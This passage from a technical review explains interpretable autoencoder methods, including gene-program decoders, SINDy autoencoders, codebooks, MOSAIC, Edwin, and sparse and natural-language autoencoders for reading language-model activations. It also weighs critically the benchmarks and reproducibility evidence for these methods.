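The denominator makes the shares add up to 1. If a coordinate has a weight of 0.7 for one gene and 0 for another, raising the coordinate by 1 roughly doubles the ratio of the first gene's share to the second's, because e^0.7 is about 2. This is true in every cell, whatever the other coordinates are, so a biologist can read the coordinate as a list of genes ordered by weight. Svensson and colleagues found that this decoder reconstructed the data somewhat less well than scVI's.

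A list of genes can still mix two biological processes. The linear decoder makes the effect of each coordinate visible, but rotating the code would give other lists that fit the data about as well.

The method expiMap, which Mohammad Lotfollahi, Sergei Rybakov and colleagues published in 2023, uses lists chosen in advance, so each coordinate has a name before training begins. It assigns each coordinate to a gene program, a set of genes that earlier research has linked to one process, such as the response to interferon (a protein that cells release when a virus attacks). In the strict version, wᵢⱼ is zero unless gene i belongs to program j.

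That name can be wrong. If the collection lacked the interferon program, the decoder would have to reconstruct an interferon response from other programs that share some of its genes. The coordinate for one of these might then rise, and a biologist who relied on its name would report the wrong process. If the coordinate had no name, the biologist would at least have a reason to look at the genes.

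expiMap has two safeguards against this. A softer version allows genes from outside the program but adds a penalty proportional to |wᵢⱼ| for each one, so it includes them only if they improve the fit enough. Users can also add coordinates that have no program. To test this, the team deliberately removed the interferon programs and then analysed cells treated with interferon. One of the added coordinates picked up the response, so the method can find a process that nobody put on the list, although a person then has to name it.

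*Identifiable deep generative models via sparse decoding* describes a VAE that uses no predefined gene sets. A prior favours decoders in which each measurement depends on only a few coordinates, and training determines which ones. This avoids mistakes in existing gene sets, but the coordinates also lack the names those sets would provide.

### Learning coordinates and an equation together

For time series, the restriction can apply to how the code changes. SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) searches for a short equation that predicts how fast each variable changes. The user supplies a library of candidate terms, such as z₁, z₁² and z₁z₂, and the method looks for a fit in which most of their coefficients are zero.

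This becomes impractical with many measurements. With three variables, there are 20 polynomial terms up to the third power, but with 128 variables there are 366,145. The measurements may also be the wrong variables, in which case no short equation exists. Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, therefore train an autoencoder and a SINDy equation together. Writing a dot for a rate of change over time, their loss is

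‖x − g(z)‖² + λ₁‖ẋ − J_g Θ(z)Ξ‖² + λ₂‖J_f ẋ − Θ(z)Ξ‖² + λ₃ Σ|ξ|

Here z = f(x) is the code, Θ(z) lists the values of the library terms, and Ξ is the table of their coefficients ξ. J_f and J_g describe how fast the outputs of the encoder and decoder change with their inputs.

A one-number example shows what each part does. A hidden quantity decays according to ż = −z, but the instrument records x = z + z². When z is 1, the reading is 2 and falls at a rate of 3. The right encoder, decoder and equation give the following:

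1. The encoder turns 2 into 1 and the decoder turns 1 back into 2, so the reconstruction error is zero.
2. Near this point, the decoder's output changes three times as fast as the code. The equation predicts that the code falls at a rate of 1, so the reading should fall at a rate of 3, as it does. The second part is zero.
3. The encoder's output changes a third as fast as the reading, so the reading's fall implies that the code falls at a rate of 1. This matches the equation, and the third part is zero.
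4. The equation has a single term, so the penalty on coefficients is small.

An encoder that simply passed x through would also have zero reconstruction error. But in that coordinate the equation is

ẋ = −2x − ½ + ½√(1 + 4x)

A library of polynomials can only approximate this, and a good approximation takes several terms. Training adjusts the encoder, decoder and coefficients together, and the total loss is lower for a coordinate with a short equation.

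Every 500 passes through the data, Champion and colleagues permanently remove all terms with coefficients smaller than 0.1. They finish training without the penalty on coefficients, because the penalty makes the remaining ones too small.

### How far the equation determines the code

Champion and colleagues' main test used the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions never settle down or repeat. They turned its three variables into 128 measurements by multiplying the variables and their cubes by fixed patterns. Of ten training runs, two found equations with seven terms, the correct number, and the rest had ten or more. Here is the better of the seven-term results:

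| | True equation | Equation found | After shifting and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ż₁ | −10z₁ + 10z₂ | −10.0z₁ − 10.9z₂ | −10.0z₁ + 10.0z₂ |
| ż₂ | 28z₁ − z₂ − z₁z₃ | −0.9z₂ + 9.6z₁z₃ | 27.7z₁ − 0.9z₂ − 5.5z₁z₃ |
| ż₃ | −2.67z₃ + z₁z₂ | −7.1 − 2.7z₃ − 3.1z₁z₂ | −2.7z₃ + 5.5z₁z₂ |

Multiplying all three coordinates by 5.5 would turn both 5.5s into 1s, leaving a close match. Each learned coordinate is therefore one of the true variables, apart from a shift and a change of scale. However, Champion and colleagues chose the shift and scales knowing the answer. The ten-term equations also had lower errors than the seven-term ones, so a researcher judging by error alone would have picked a wrong equation.

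In another test, the data were a simulated video of a pendulum with 2,601 pixels per frame, and the code was a single number. Five of ten runs found the correct equation, z̈ = −sin z, where two dots stand for acceleration, and these five had the lowest errors. If the network had used twice the angle, the equation would have been z̈ = −2 sin(z/2), and the library had no sin(z/2) term. A researcher who sees z̈ = −sin z can therefore recognise the coordinate as the pendulum's angle.

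Other equations are less informative. In the decay example, z³ obeys an equation just as short as the one for z, because its rate of change is 3z² × (−z) = −3z³. Runs on a simulated spiral wave also produced different equations of the same length. Nine of the ten runs found equations with two terms, three describing a linear oscillation and six a nonlinear one, with similar errors. The simulation had a single starting point, so the data probably covered too little of the system's behaviour to show which was right.

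The library also limits what the method can find. If the library had polynomials but no sine, the method could find −z + z³/6, which is close to −sin z for small swings. But at an angle of 3 radians, close to upright, gravity gives the pendulum an acceleration of −0.14, while the polynomial gives +1.5, which is in the wrong direction. The method can combine terms in unexpected ways, but it can't add a term to the library, and Champion and colleagues knew the equations behind all three of their tests.

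Noise is another problem because the method needs rates of change. If readings are 0.02 seconds apart and each has a random error of about 0.01, a speed calculated from two neighbouring readings is off by about 0.7. Champion and colleagues say their method needs almost noise-free data. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (Ding, 2026) adds a network that estimates the measurement errors and subtracts them first. This worked on the Lorenz system, the only one Ding tested. *Discovering Governing Equations from Partial Measurements with Deep Delay Autoencoders* (2022) deals with missing variables by giving the encoder earlier readings as well as the current one.

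### A readable encoder

Even when the decoder or the equation is easy to read, the encoder is usually an ordinary deep network. Vinuesa and colleagues describe work in which Miles Cranmer and colleagues restrict the encoder so that each coordinate depends on only a few inputs, then search for a formula that computes the coordinate from those inputs.

Limiting each coordinate to a few inputs makes the search for its formula much easier than fitting one to an unrestricted network after training. There are 500,500 ways to multiply two of 1,000 inputs together (counting squares), but only six with three inputs. The approach suits quantities that depend on only a few measurements. It would exclude the overall brightness of a picture, which depends on every pixel even though its formula is just an average.

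### Codebooks and prototypes

A code can also consist of choices from a fixed menu. In the vector-quantised VAE, which Aaron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2017, the encoder's output is replaced by the nearest entry e in a learned list called a codebook. Leaving out the weights on its parts, the loss is

‖x − g(e)‖² + ‖f(x) − e‖²

The second part pulls the entry and the encoder's output towards each other. A person can name an entry by looking at the inputs that select it.

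Van den Oord and colleagues trained such a network on recorded speech without transcripts, using a codebook of 128 entries. They then labelled each entry with the phoneme (speech sound) it most often accompanied. These labels were right only 49.3% of the time, but always guessing the most common of the 41 phonemes would have been right just 7.2% of the time. The network had learned something close to a unit of language. On small photographs, a network of the same kind needed 4.67 bits to describe each number in the data, about 4% more than the 4.51 bits needed by a VAE with a continuous code.

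A codebook suits things that come in distinct kinds. It would divide a gradual quantity, such as the brightness of a dimmed lamp, into steps, and a researcher might mistake the steps for natural categories. Long codes are also hard to read. A picture may need a grid of a thousand entries, and the effect of one entry may depend on its neighbours.

A prototype is a code that the decoder can turn into a complete example. In 2018, Oscar Li and colleagues built a digit classifier that compares a picture's code with 15 prototypes, each of which decodes into a recognisable digit. Penalties keep every prototype close to some training picture and every training picture close to some prototype. The classifier was right on 99.22% of test digits, compared with 99.24% for a similar network without prototypes. A user can see which examples a picture resembles, but not which features make it similar.

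### From identifiable factors to named measurements

Fan, Elhendawy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, combine a readable decoder with the theory of identifiable factors. Their method is for time series from a system that switches between two known states, such as a folded and an unfolded molecule. In the first stage, a VAE uses the state labels and the order of events to separate the factors, with an unrestricted decoder. The second stage freezes the encoder and trains an additive decoder, in which each coordinate zⱼ has a small network fⱼ of its own. The influence of coordinate j on measurement i is how much that measurement changes when the coordinate goes from −1 to +1:

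Aᵢⱼ = |fⱼ(+1)ᵢ − fⱼ(−1)ᵢ|

Penalizing the entropy of each coordinate's influences encourages that coordinate to affect only a few measurements. With four measurements, equal influences have an entropy of 1.39, and influences in the proportions 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0 have an entropy of 0.33.

Fan and colleagues simulated a short RNA molecule that folds into a hairpin, using 28 measurements named after its building blocks. The labels recorded whether the pair of blocks that closes the loop was intact. MOSAIC picked out the coordinate that differed most between the two states. Over five runs, 88% of the eight measurements most strongly linked to that coordinate were on the loop, compared with 62.5% for an earlier method with an unrestricted decoder and 75% for a sparse form of PCA. MOSAIC and the earlier method both predicted the state correctly about 91% of the time, so the readable decoder did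 not measurably reduce accuracy.

When the team defined the two states by contacts in the hairpin's stem, the influences moved to the stem. A second test used a protein described by 132 angles. Of the 40 strongest influences, 30 were in the region whose folding defined the labels, compared with 16 for ordinary PCA and about 12 expected by chance. MOSAIC was much less precise for a simulated chemical plant with several kinds of fault, where the expected group of sensors had only 7% more influence than the next group.

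Fan and colleagues prove that if the factors are independent, the best additive fit recovers each factor's average effect, even when the true effects aren't additive. But it misses effects that exist only in combination. If a measurement equals z₁z₂ and both factors average zero, neither has any effect on average, and the measurement appears on neither list. An effect such as z² is also missed, because it is the same at −1 and +1. Fan and colleagues suggest comparing the errors of the free and additive decoders on new data, since a large gap would show that the additive form leaves something out.

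In all of these tests, the team knew in advance which group of measurements to expect. They present MOSAIC as a way to generate hypotheses. The method also needs measurements that are meaningful individually, unlike pixels.

### Equations for both the code and the decoder

SINDy autoencoders give the code an equation but leave the decoder as a network. Edwin, which Chung, Mohan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy*, finds short formulas for both. Its data are proportions that are never negative and add up to 1 at each moment, such as the fractions of particles in different places. It approximates the proportion in place i at time t by

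q(i, t) = exp(−Σₖ Zₖ(t) Yₖ(i)) / Ω(t)

where Ω(t) makes the proportions add up to 1. Z is the code, and Y plays the role of the decoder. Edwin has no encoder, so it isn't strictly an autoencoder. It adjusts Z and Y directly to fit the data, while sparse regression looks for an equation for how Z changes and a formula for Y in terms of known quantities such as position.

For simulated particles spreading out from a point, Edwin used one coordinate and found that Y was about 3.2x₁² + 3.4x₂² and that Ż was proportional to −Z². The first formula describes a bell curve whose width depends on Z, and the second means that Z falls as 1/t. Together they identify Z as the inverse of the variance, which grows steadily with time. A researcher with only the equation for Z would have had to guess what Z represented.

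On four kinds of simulated data, Edwin copied its input about as accurately as plain and SINDy autoencoders with codes of the same length. Its equations were similar in ten runs with different starting values, while the SINDy autoencoder's differed substantially from run to run. The comparison probably favours Edwin, because Chung and colleagues did not tune the autoencoders' settings for the comparison. When conditions changed, Edwin also predicted poorly until it received some new data. Its errors were then typically at least ten times smaller than those of the other methods.

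Edwin's formula doesn't suit all proportions. If two groups of particles stay in place and only their relative sizes change, the logarithm of the total is generally not a short sum of products, so Edwin could need many coordinates to represent a single cause. Its equations for the code contain only polynomials, and too much noise will lead it to select an equation simpler than the true one.

Chung and colleagues also applied Edwin to microscope measurements of RNA and fat particles clumping together, for which no equation was known. The data were the proportions of clusters of 1 to 12 particles at 28 moments. From nine candidate terms for Y, Edwin chose log k, where k is the size of the cluster, so the proportion of clusters of size k is proportional to k^(−Z). The code followed

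Ż = rZ(1 − Z/τ)

and fell from about 2.75 towards τ = 1.41. At the start, pairs were therefore about 15% as common as single particles, and they approached 38%. Diluting the fat particles lowered r, and adding RNA raised it, while τ stayed about the same. This is what one would expect if r reflects how often particles meet and stick, so the new experiments support that reading of the equation.

Researchers already knew that cluster sizes often follow power laws of this kind. More surprisingly, Chung and colleagues suggest that the process is limited at first by how quickly particles meet and later by how readily they stick. They infer this from the values of Z at the beginning and end, and confirming it would take a separate experiment on how often collisions lead to sticking.

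## Do wide, sparse codes give readable features?

A linear decoder is the easiest kind to read because each number in the code adds a fixed pattern to the output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) combines a linear decoder with a wide code in which only a few numbers are non-zero for any given input. In the best-known use of SAEs, researchers train one to make a different neural network readable.

Researchers take a trained network, such as a language model, and record its activations, the lists of numbers inside it, while it processes a large amount of text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) then learns to reproduce those lists. The numbers in an activation, called neurons, are hard to name because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers hope that each number in the SAE's code will respond to only one thing.

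### The equations, and why the code is wide

For an activation x with n numbers, the encoder and decoder compute

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the b's are constants learned in training. Each code number zⱼ has its own direction dⱼ, a list of n numbers, and researchers call the pair a feature. The usual loss, as in older sparse autoencoders, is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the code, |z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|.

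Other versions limit the number of active features directly. TopK keeps the k largest code numbers and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and zeroes anything below it, so the number of active features can vary between texts.

Every step here is linear except the one that sets numbers to zero. A feature becomes active when the activation points far enough in one direction, and it then adds a multiple of dⱼ to the copy. This calculation is easy to follow, but the activations come from many nonlinear layers, so the path from the text to the feature is as hard to trace as before.

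Researchers make the code wider than the input because of the superposition hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by using overlapping directions, one for each concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives 16, 32 and 64 as typical ratios of code length to activation length.

Suppose a network represents three concepts with two neurons, using directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second concept is present, with strength 2, the activation is (−1, 1.73). The first neuron would also be −1 if the third concept were present instead at the same strength, so it has no clear meaning. An encoder that takes the dot product of the activation with each direction gets −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU turns these into the code (0, 2, 0). The decoder reproduces the activation exactly from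 this code.

This depends on few concepts being present at once. If the first two are present with strength 1, the same encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right concepts at half their strength. If all three are equally strong, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), so no encoder could detect them.

### Naming a feature

To name a feature, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so a language model usually does this. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". A second copy receives only the description and 100 new texts, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The share it gets right is the feature's interpretability score,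 and guessing would give about 0.5.

Knowing when a feature is active doesn't show what it does. Steering tests its effect by adding a multiple of dⱼ to the activations while the network runs, much like a latent traversal. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that were active while Qwen3 language models refused a harmful request. Strengthening selected features made the models refuse other requests. However, the researchers counted any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, which is a crude measure.

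### What SAEs have found

In early work on small language models, researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology. They have since trained SAEs on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Scientific models allow a stricter test because biologists have already labelled many of the things a feature might represent.

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied a small version of ESM-2, a language model trained on proteins, which are sequences of amino acids, instead of text. The model has 320 neurons per layer, and they trained SAEs with 10,240 features on it. They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a protein database that labels binding sites and other functional parts. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 different concepts, and the neurons covered up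 to 15.

Part of this difference arises because there are 32 times as many features as neurons, which gives more chances of a match. Proportionally, 25% of features match, compared with 14% of neurons. A control experiment is more convincing. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained SAEs on the result, hundreds of features still matched single amino acids, but none matched a biological concept. The biological features therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned.

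Naming a feature after the concept it matches best can still make the name too narrow. Three features matched the barrel-shaped part of one family of proteins, but only one was specific to that family. The other two also responded to similar barrels in other proteins. Most features matched no concept on the list, and Simon and Zou had a language model write descriptions for these.

Automatic descriptions now exist for very large codes. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 annotated all 16,384 features of an SAE for a later protein model, assigning 2,984 to binding sites and 1,189 to catalytic function. Some of these descriptions may be wrong.

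Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, checked the descriptions separately. Boltz-1 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. They first gave a language model four stretches of protein that activated a feature and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. A feature passed if the language model was right in at least half of the trials, and only 17 of 141 rarely active features did. A simple rule based only on which amino acids activated the feature did slightly better than the language model and passed 16 of the same 17. The test therefore mostly found features that consistently responded to the same amino acid.

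Jedryszek and Crook compared the more specific claims in the descriptions of these 17 features with existing labels. All the claims about amino acids held up, as did 11 of the 16 testable claims about their surroundings. One feature responded to the histidine in a three-part pattern found in many kinases, a type of enzyme. It detected nine of the 23 examples in the data, and in proteins containing the pattern it was active nowhere else. Three others were linked to places where proteins bind zinc, as was a fourth feature that had narrowly failed the odd-one-out test. The SAE recovered this known biology without being given any labels.

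When labels exist, a supervised probe is often a better tool than an SAE. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), supervised probes predicted and steered better than single SAE features whenever a label was available. The case for SAEs is strongest for concepts that nobody has thought to label, but these are also the hardest to check.

A model's own neurons, with small values set to zero, can be slightly easier to describe than SAE features, but they give a much less complete account of the model. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) studied a model of patients' disease histories and scored how well simple rules could recover each feature. These neurons scored 0.751, compared with 0.699 for the SAE and 0.220 for random directions. However, the neurons left out 81% of the variance in the activations, while the SAE left out only 0.2%.

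### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A readable feature isn't necessarily one that the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and mixed about 20 of 3,200 features. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. Four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the problem was solvable. The other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance.

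Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so they compared trained SAEs with partly random versions. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and SAEs with 73,728 features. One version kept the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another did the same for the encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move only within about 37 degrees of its random start.

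The main results were as follows:

| Test | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Sparse probing measures how well a single feature can identify a concept, such as the language of a text. Causal editing replaces part of the code for one word with part of the code for another. For example, an edit that puts part of the code for Tokyo into the code for Paris has worked if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language of Paris.

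The baselines in the table are only partly random, because their figures for variance and causal editing come from the soft-frozen version, which leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction that starts at right angles to a true feature can move 37 degrees towards it and reach a cosine similarity of 0.6, where 1 means the same direction. The encoder was also free to learn. With a fully frozen encoder or decoder, the variance explained fell to about 0.6 and the causal editing score to between 0.57 and 0.63. Only about 30% of the features with a frozen encoder had interpretability scores above 0.7.

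The near-ties are still a serious problem for the tests. If the scores measure whether an SAE has found the model's own features, a fully trained SAE should do much better than one whose directions must stay near random ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. They suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

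This control, in which Korznikov and colleagues restricted the SAE but left the model unchanged, showed that an SAE can score highly without having learned the right directions. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou instead scrambled the model and trained the SAE as usual, which showed that the biological features came from the model.

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing SAEs. Chanin measured how much scores vary by chance by repeating each test on one SAE, from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B that Korznikov and colleagues mainly used. Scores from two single runs need to differ by about 0.016 for interpretability and 0.035 for single-feature probing before the difference is reliable. The 0.03 interpretability gap between trained and random versions is therefore probably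 real, though small, but the 0.03 probing gap could be noise.

Two of the six tests had worse problems. Spurious correlation removal trains a probe on deliberately biased data, for example data in which every doctor is male, and then measures how much switching off the gender features reduces the bias. Chanin built artificial data with known features and ran the test on a perfect SAE, which scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off the features for one class damages only the probe for that class. With 50 or more features switched off, its scores fell as the SAEs received more training. Chanin recommends against using either test.

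The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of five, but it too distinguished poorly between similar SAEs. Much of the progress in SAE design consists of small improvements on such tests, so some of it may be due to luck.

### Different features from different runs

If SAEs found a model's true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds should find the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that only about 30% of features recurred in a second run on Meta's language model Llama-3-8B.

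The amount of training data is one reason features differ. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was almost as good as with 500 million, but only 2% of features had a close match in the larger run. With 50 million, 29% did.

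Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the most important features in several models were less reproducible than features chosen at random. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions suffered when they removed each one. About 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

They traced this to a few enormous values in the activations, which can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Suppose the SAE has to reproduce the activation (10, 0). It could use one feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 10, or two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 8.33, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK limits only how many features are active, so if the limit leaves room for both, using a single feature has no advantage. Many other pairs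 work equally well, and different runs can learn different pairs.

This also explains why such features look important. Removing one of the pair changes the copy from (10, 0) to (5, −6.67) or (5, 6.67), which halves the first coordinate and adds a large error in the second. A penalty on the size of the code favours the single feature, because its strength is 10 while the pair's strengths total 16.7. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, adding this penalty to TopK raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in the quality of the copies.

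Delisle and Tan also removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred. But across all features the share remained between 44% and 68%, so the dominant direction was only part of the problem.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that the differences between runs are less arbitrary than they look. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features reappeared in nearly every run and a tenth in almost none. The 75% average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but Paulo and Belrose studied a different model and used a stricter rule that compared encoders as well as decoders.

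The unstable features mattered less to the model's predictions. Removing them had little effect, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often. Many unstable features responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments, while stable features more often responded to phrases or broader groups of meanings.

The unstable features from different runs also lay in roughly the same subspace. If several true features lie in one plane, different runs can recover the plane but learn different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

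In GPT-2, the shared subspace was much larger than a plane, with an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so knowing it narrows down an individual feature only slightly. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that this causes every unstable feature.

The Boltz-1 features are a possible exception. The four zinc features and the kinase feature were all unstable, although they agreed well with known biology. Jedryszek and Crook looked for, but found no evidence of, a subspace that these five shared with features from other runs. Five features are too few to refute the general claim, but they show that discarding unstable features can remove some that reflect real biology.

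Stability is nevertheless a useful check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, features could still get high interpretability scores, but few of them recurred. A researcher who read only the feature descriptions might not have noticed that the model was untrained.

Changes to training can also favour features that recur. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to SAEs for a small language model. The share of working features that recurred across three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, in the setting they examined most closely, the number of working features fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number that recurred therefore rose only from at most about 300 to about 600, and much of the percentage gain came from losing features that didn't recur.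 They suspect that training a smaller SAE would have a similar effect.

### When a concept is a curve

An SAE represents a concept as a direction, with a number for how strongly it is present. This suits a concept like "legal text" but not the days of the week, which repeat in a cycle. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models place the days on a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, confirmed this in Llama-3.1-8B and found other curved arrangements for colours, temperatures and years. When they moved activations gradually from one day's position to the next, the model's predictions changed smoothly between the two days, which suggests that the model uses the arrangement.

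Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). An SAE can reproduce these points in different ways:

- A few features can span the plane of the circle, like the axes of a map. Bhalla and colleagues call this *capture*. It keeps the circle in one small group of features, but none of them stands for a day. The first coordinate, for example, is the same for Tuesday and Sunday.
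- Each day can have a feature of its own, which they call *tiling*. The features are easy to name, but nothing in a list of them shows that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday.
- Many overlapping features can share the work, some responding to one day and others to several. They call this *dilution*, and it has neither advantage.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and found mostly dilution. Reproducing a curve well took many more features than the number of dimensions it occupies. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade. Someone who saw only one of these features would probably not guess that the model arranges years along a curve.

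Curves may also explain some other problems with SAEs. Different runs can divide the same circle in different ways, so their features don't match. Steering can fail because adding a single direction moves the activation off the curve. For example, halfway along a straight line from Monday to Thursday, the activation is at (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre of the circle and far from the points for all seven days.

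To recover curves from a trained SAE, Bhalla and colleagues group features by when they are active. They set sᵢ to 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit a model from physics called the Ising model:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of features. The numbers hᵢ account for how common each feature is, and Jᵢⱼ measures how two features are related after controlling for the others. Features that span a curve together tend to have a positive J, while features for different days tend to have a negative one, because a word that means Tuesday doesn't also mean Friday. A large positive or negative J suggests that the features belong together. Comparing the features' directions worked much less well, because features for different parts of a curve can point in very different directions.

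The method found groups of features for temperature, colour and political bias without using labels. It also found an unexpected group that tracked how uncertain scientific measurements were. But Bhalla and colleagues consider grouping a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the statistics less clear.

An alternative is to make the features themselves nonlinear. In 2025, Thomas Dooms and Ward Gauderis proposed bilinear autoencoders, whose features use products of pairs of activation numbers. A single feature could then compute x₁² + x₂², which is the same for every day on the circle and so could represent "day of the week" as a whole. However, such a feature is no longer a direction, so a researcher can't simply add it to an activation. It is too early to tell whether nonlinear features would be more readable in practice.

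### Features of the model and features of the world

Even a perfect SAE would show only what a model represents, and the model may be wrong. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, make this their main objection to using such methods for scientific discovery. They accept that SAEs have recovered real biological concepts from ESM-2, but give examples of models that predict well without learning the mechanism behind their data.

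For example, a network trained on the orbits of planets predicted their paths accurately, but when Keyon Vafa and colleagues probed it, they found that it had not learned Newton's laws. Even a well-trained SAE could hardly find a feature for gravitational force in such a network. Another study examined models of gene activity in single cells and found that their internal connections reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others. A biologist could accurately describe a feature from such a model and still draw the wrong conclusion about what would happen if a gene were switched off.

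Posner and colleagues conclude that models should learn reusable mechanisms during training, since later analysis can't extract mechanisms a model hasn't learned. That seems right for the orbit network, but SAE features can still suggest scientific hypotheses to test outside the model. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* gives an example with nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Features associated with heat resistance picked out chemical bonds already known to stabilise nanobodies, along with some amino acids that nobody had linked to stability before. Testing whether these amino acids matter would require replacing them in real nanobodies and measuring the temperature at which the proteins unfold.

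## Can the code be written in ordinary language?

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of active features that someone still has to name. A natural language autoencoder avoids the naming step because its code is a passage of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), and Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related one. The encoder, a language model, receives one activation from another language model, the target, and writes a description of it. The decoder, also a language model, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

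### How the training works

The encoder and decoder both start as copies of the target. A language model normally begins by converting each input token into a list of numbers. The encoder's prompt contains a placeholder token, and the activation replaces that token's list. The encoder then writes a description of four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in all. The decoder keeps only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns the decoder's activation at the last token into a reconstruction of the original activation.

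The loss is the usual reconstruction error, ‖x − g(z)‖², where x is the activation and the code z is now the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the decoder does no better than always predicting the average activation and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect.

The encoder and decoder can't simply start as copies of the target, because the encoder has never received an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense. The team therefore gave snippets of text to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. Claude received only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activations contain. The team trained the encoder to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the decoder to produce the activations from the summaries. After this training,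 the pair explained about 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

The main training then drops the summaries. The decoder learns by ordinary gradient descent, but the encoder can't, because words can't be adjusted by small amounts. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with a reward of −‖x − g(z)‖². The encoder writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the better ones more likely. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.4, so the last description becomes more likely and the first less likely. A KL penalty keeps the encoder's choice of words close to what it was after the warm start. In early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

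By the end, the autoencoders for three Claude models explained 0.6–0.8 of the variance.

### Why the words need not be true

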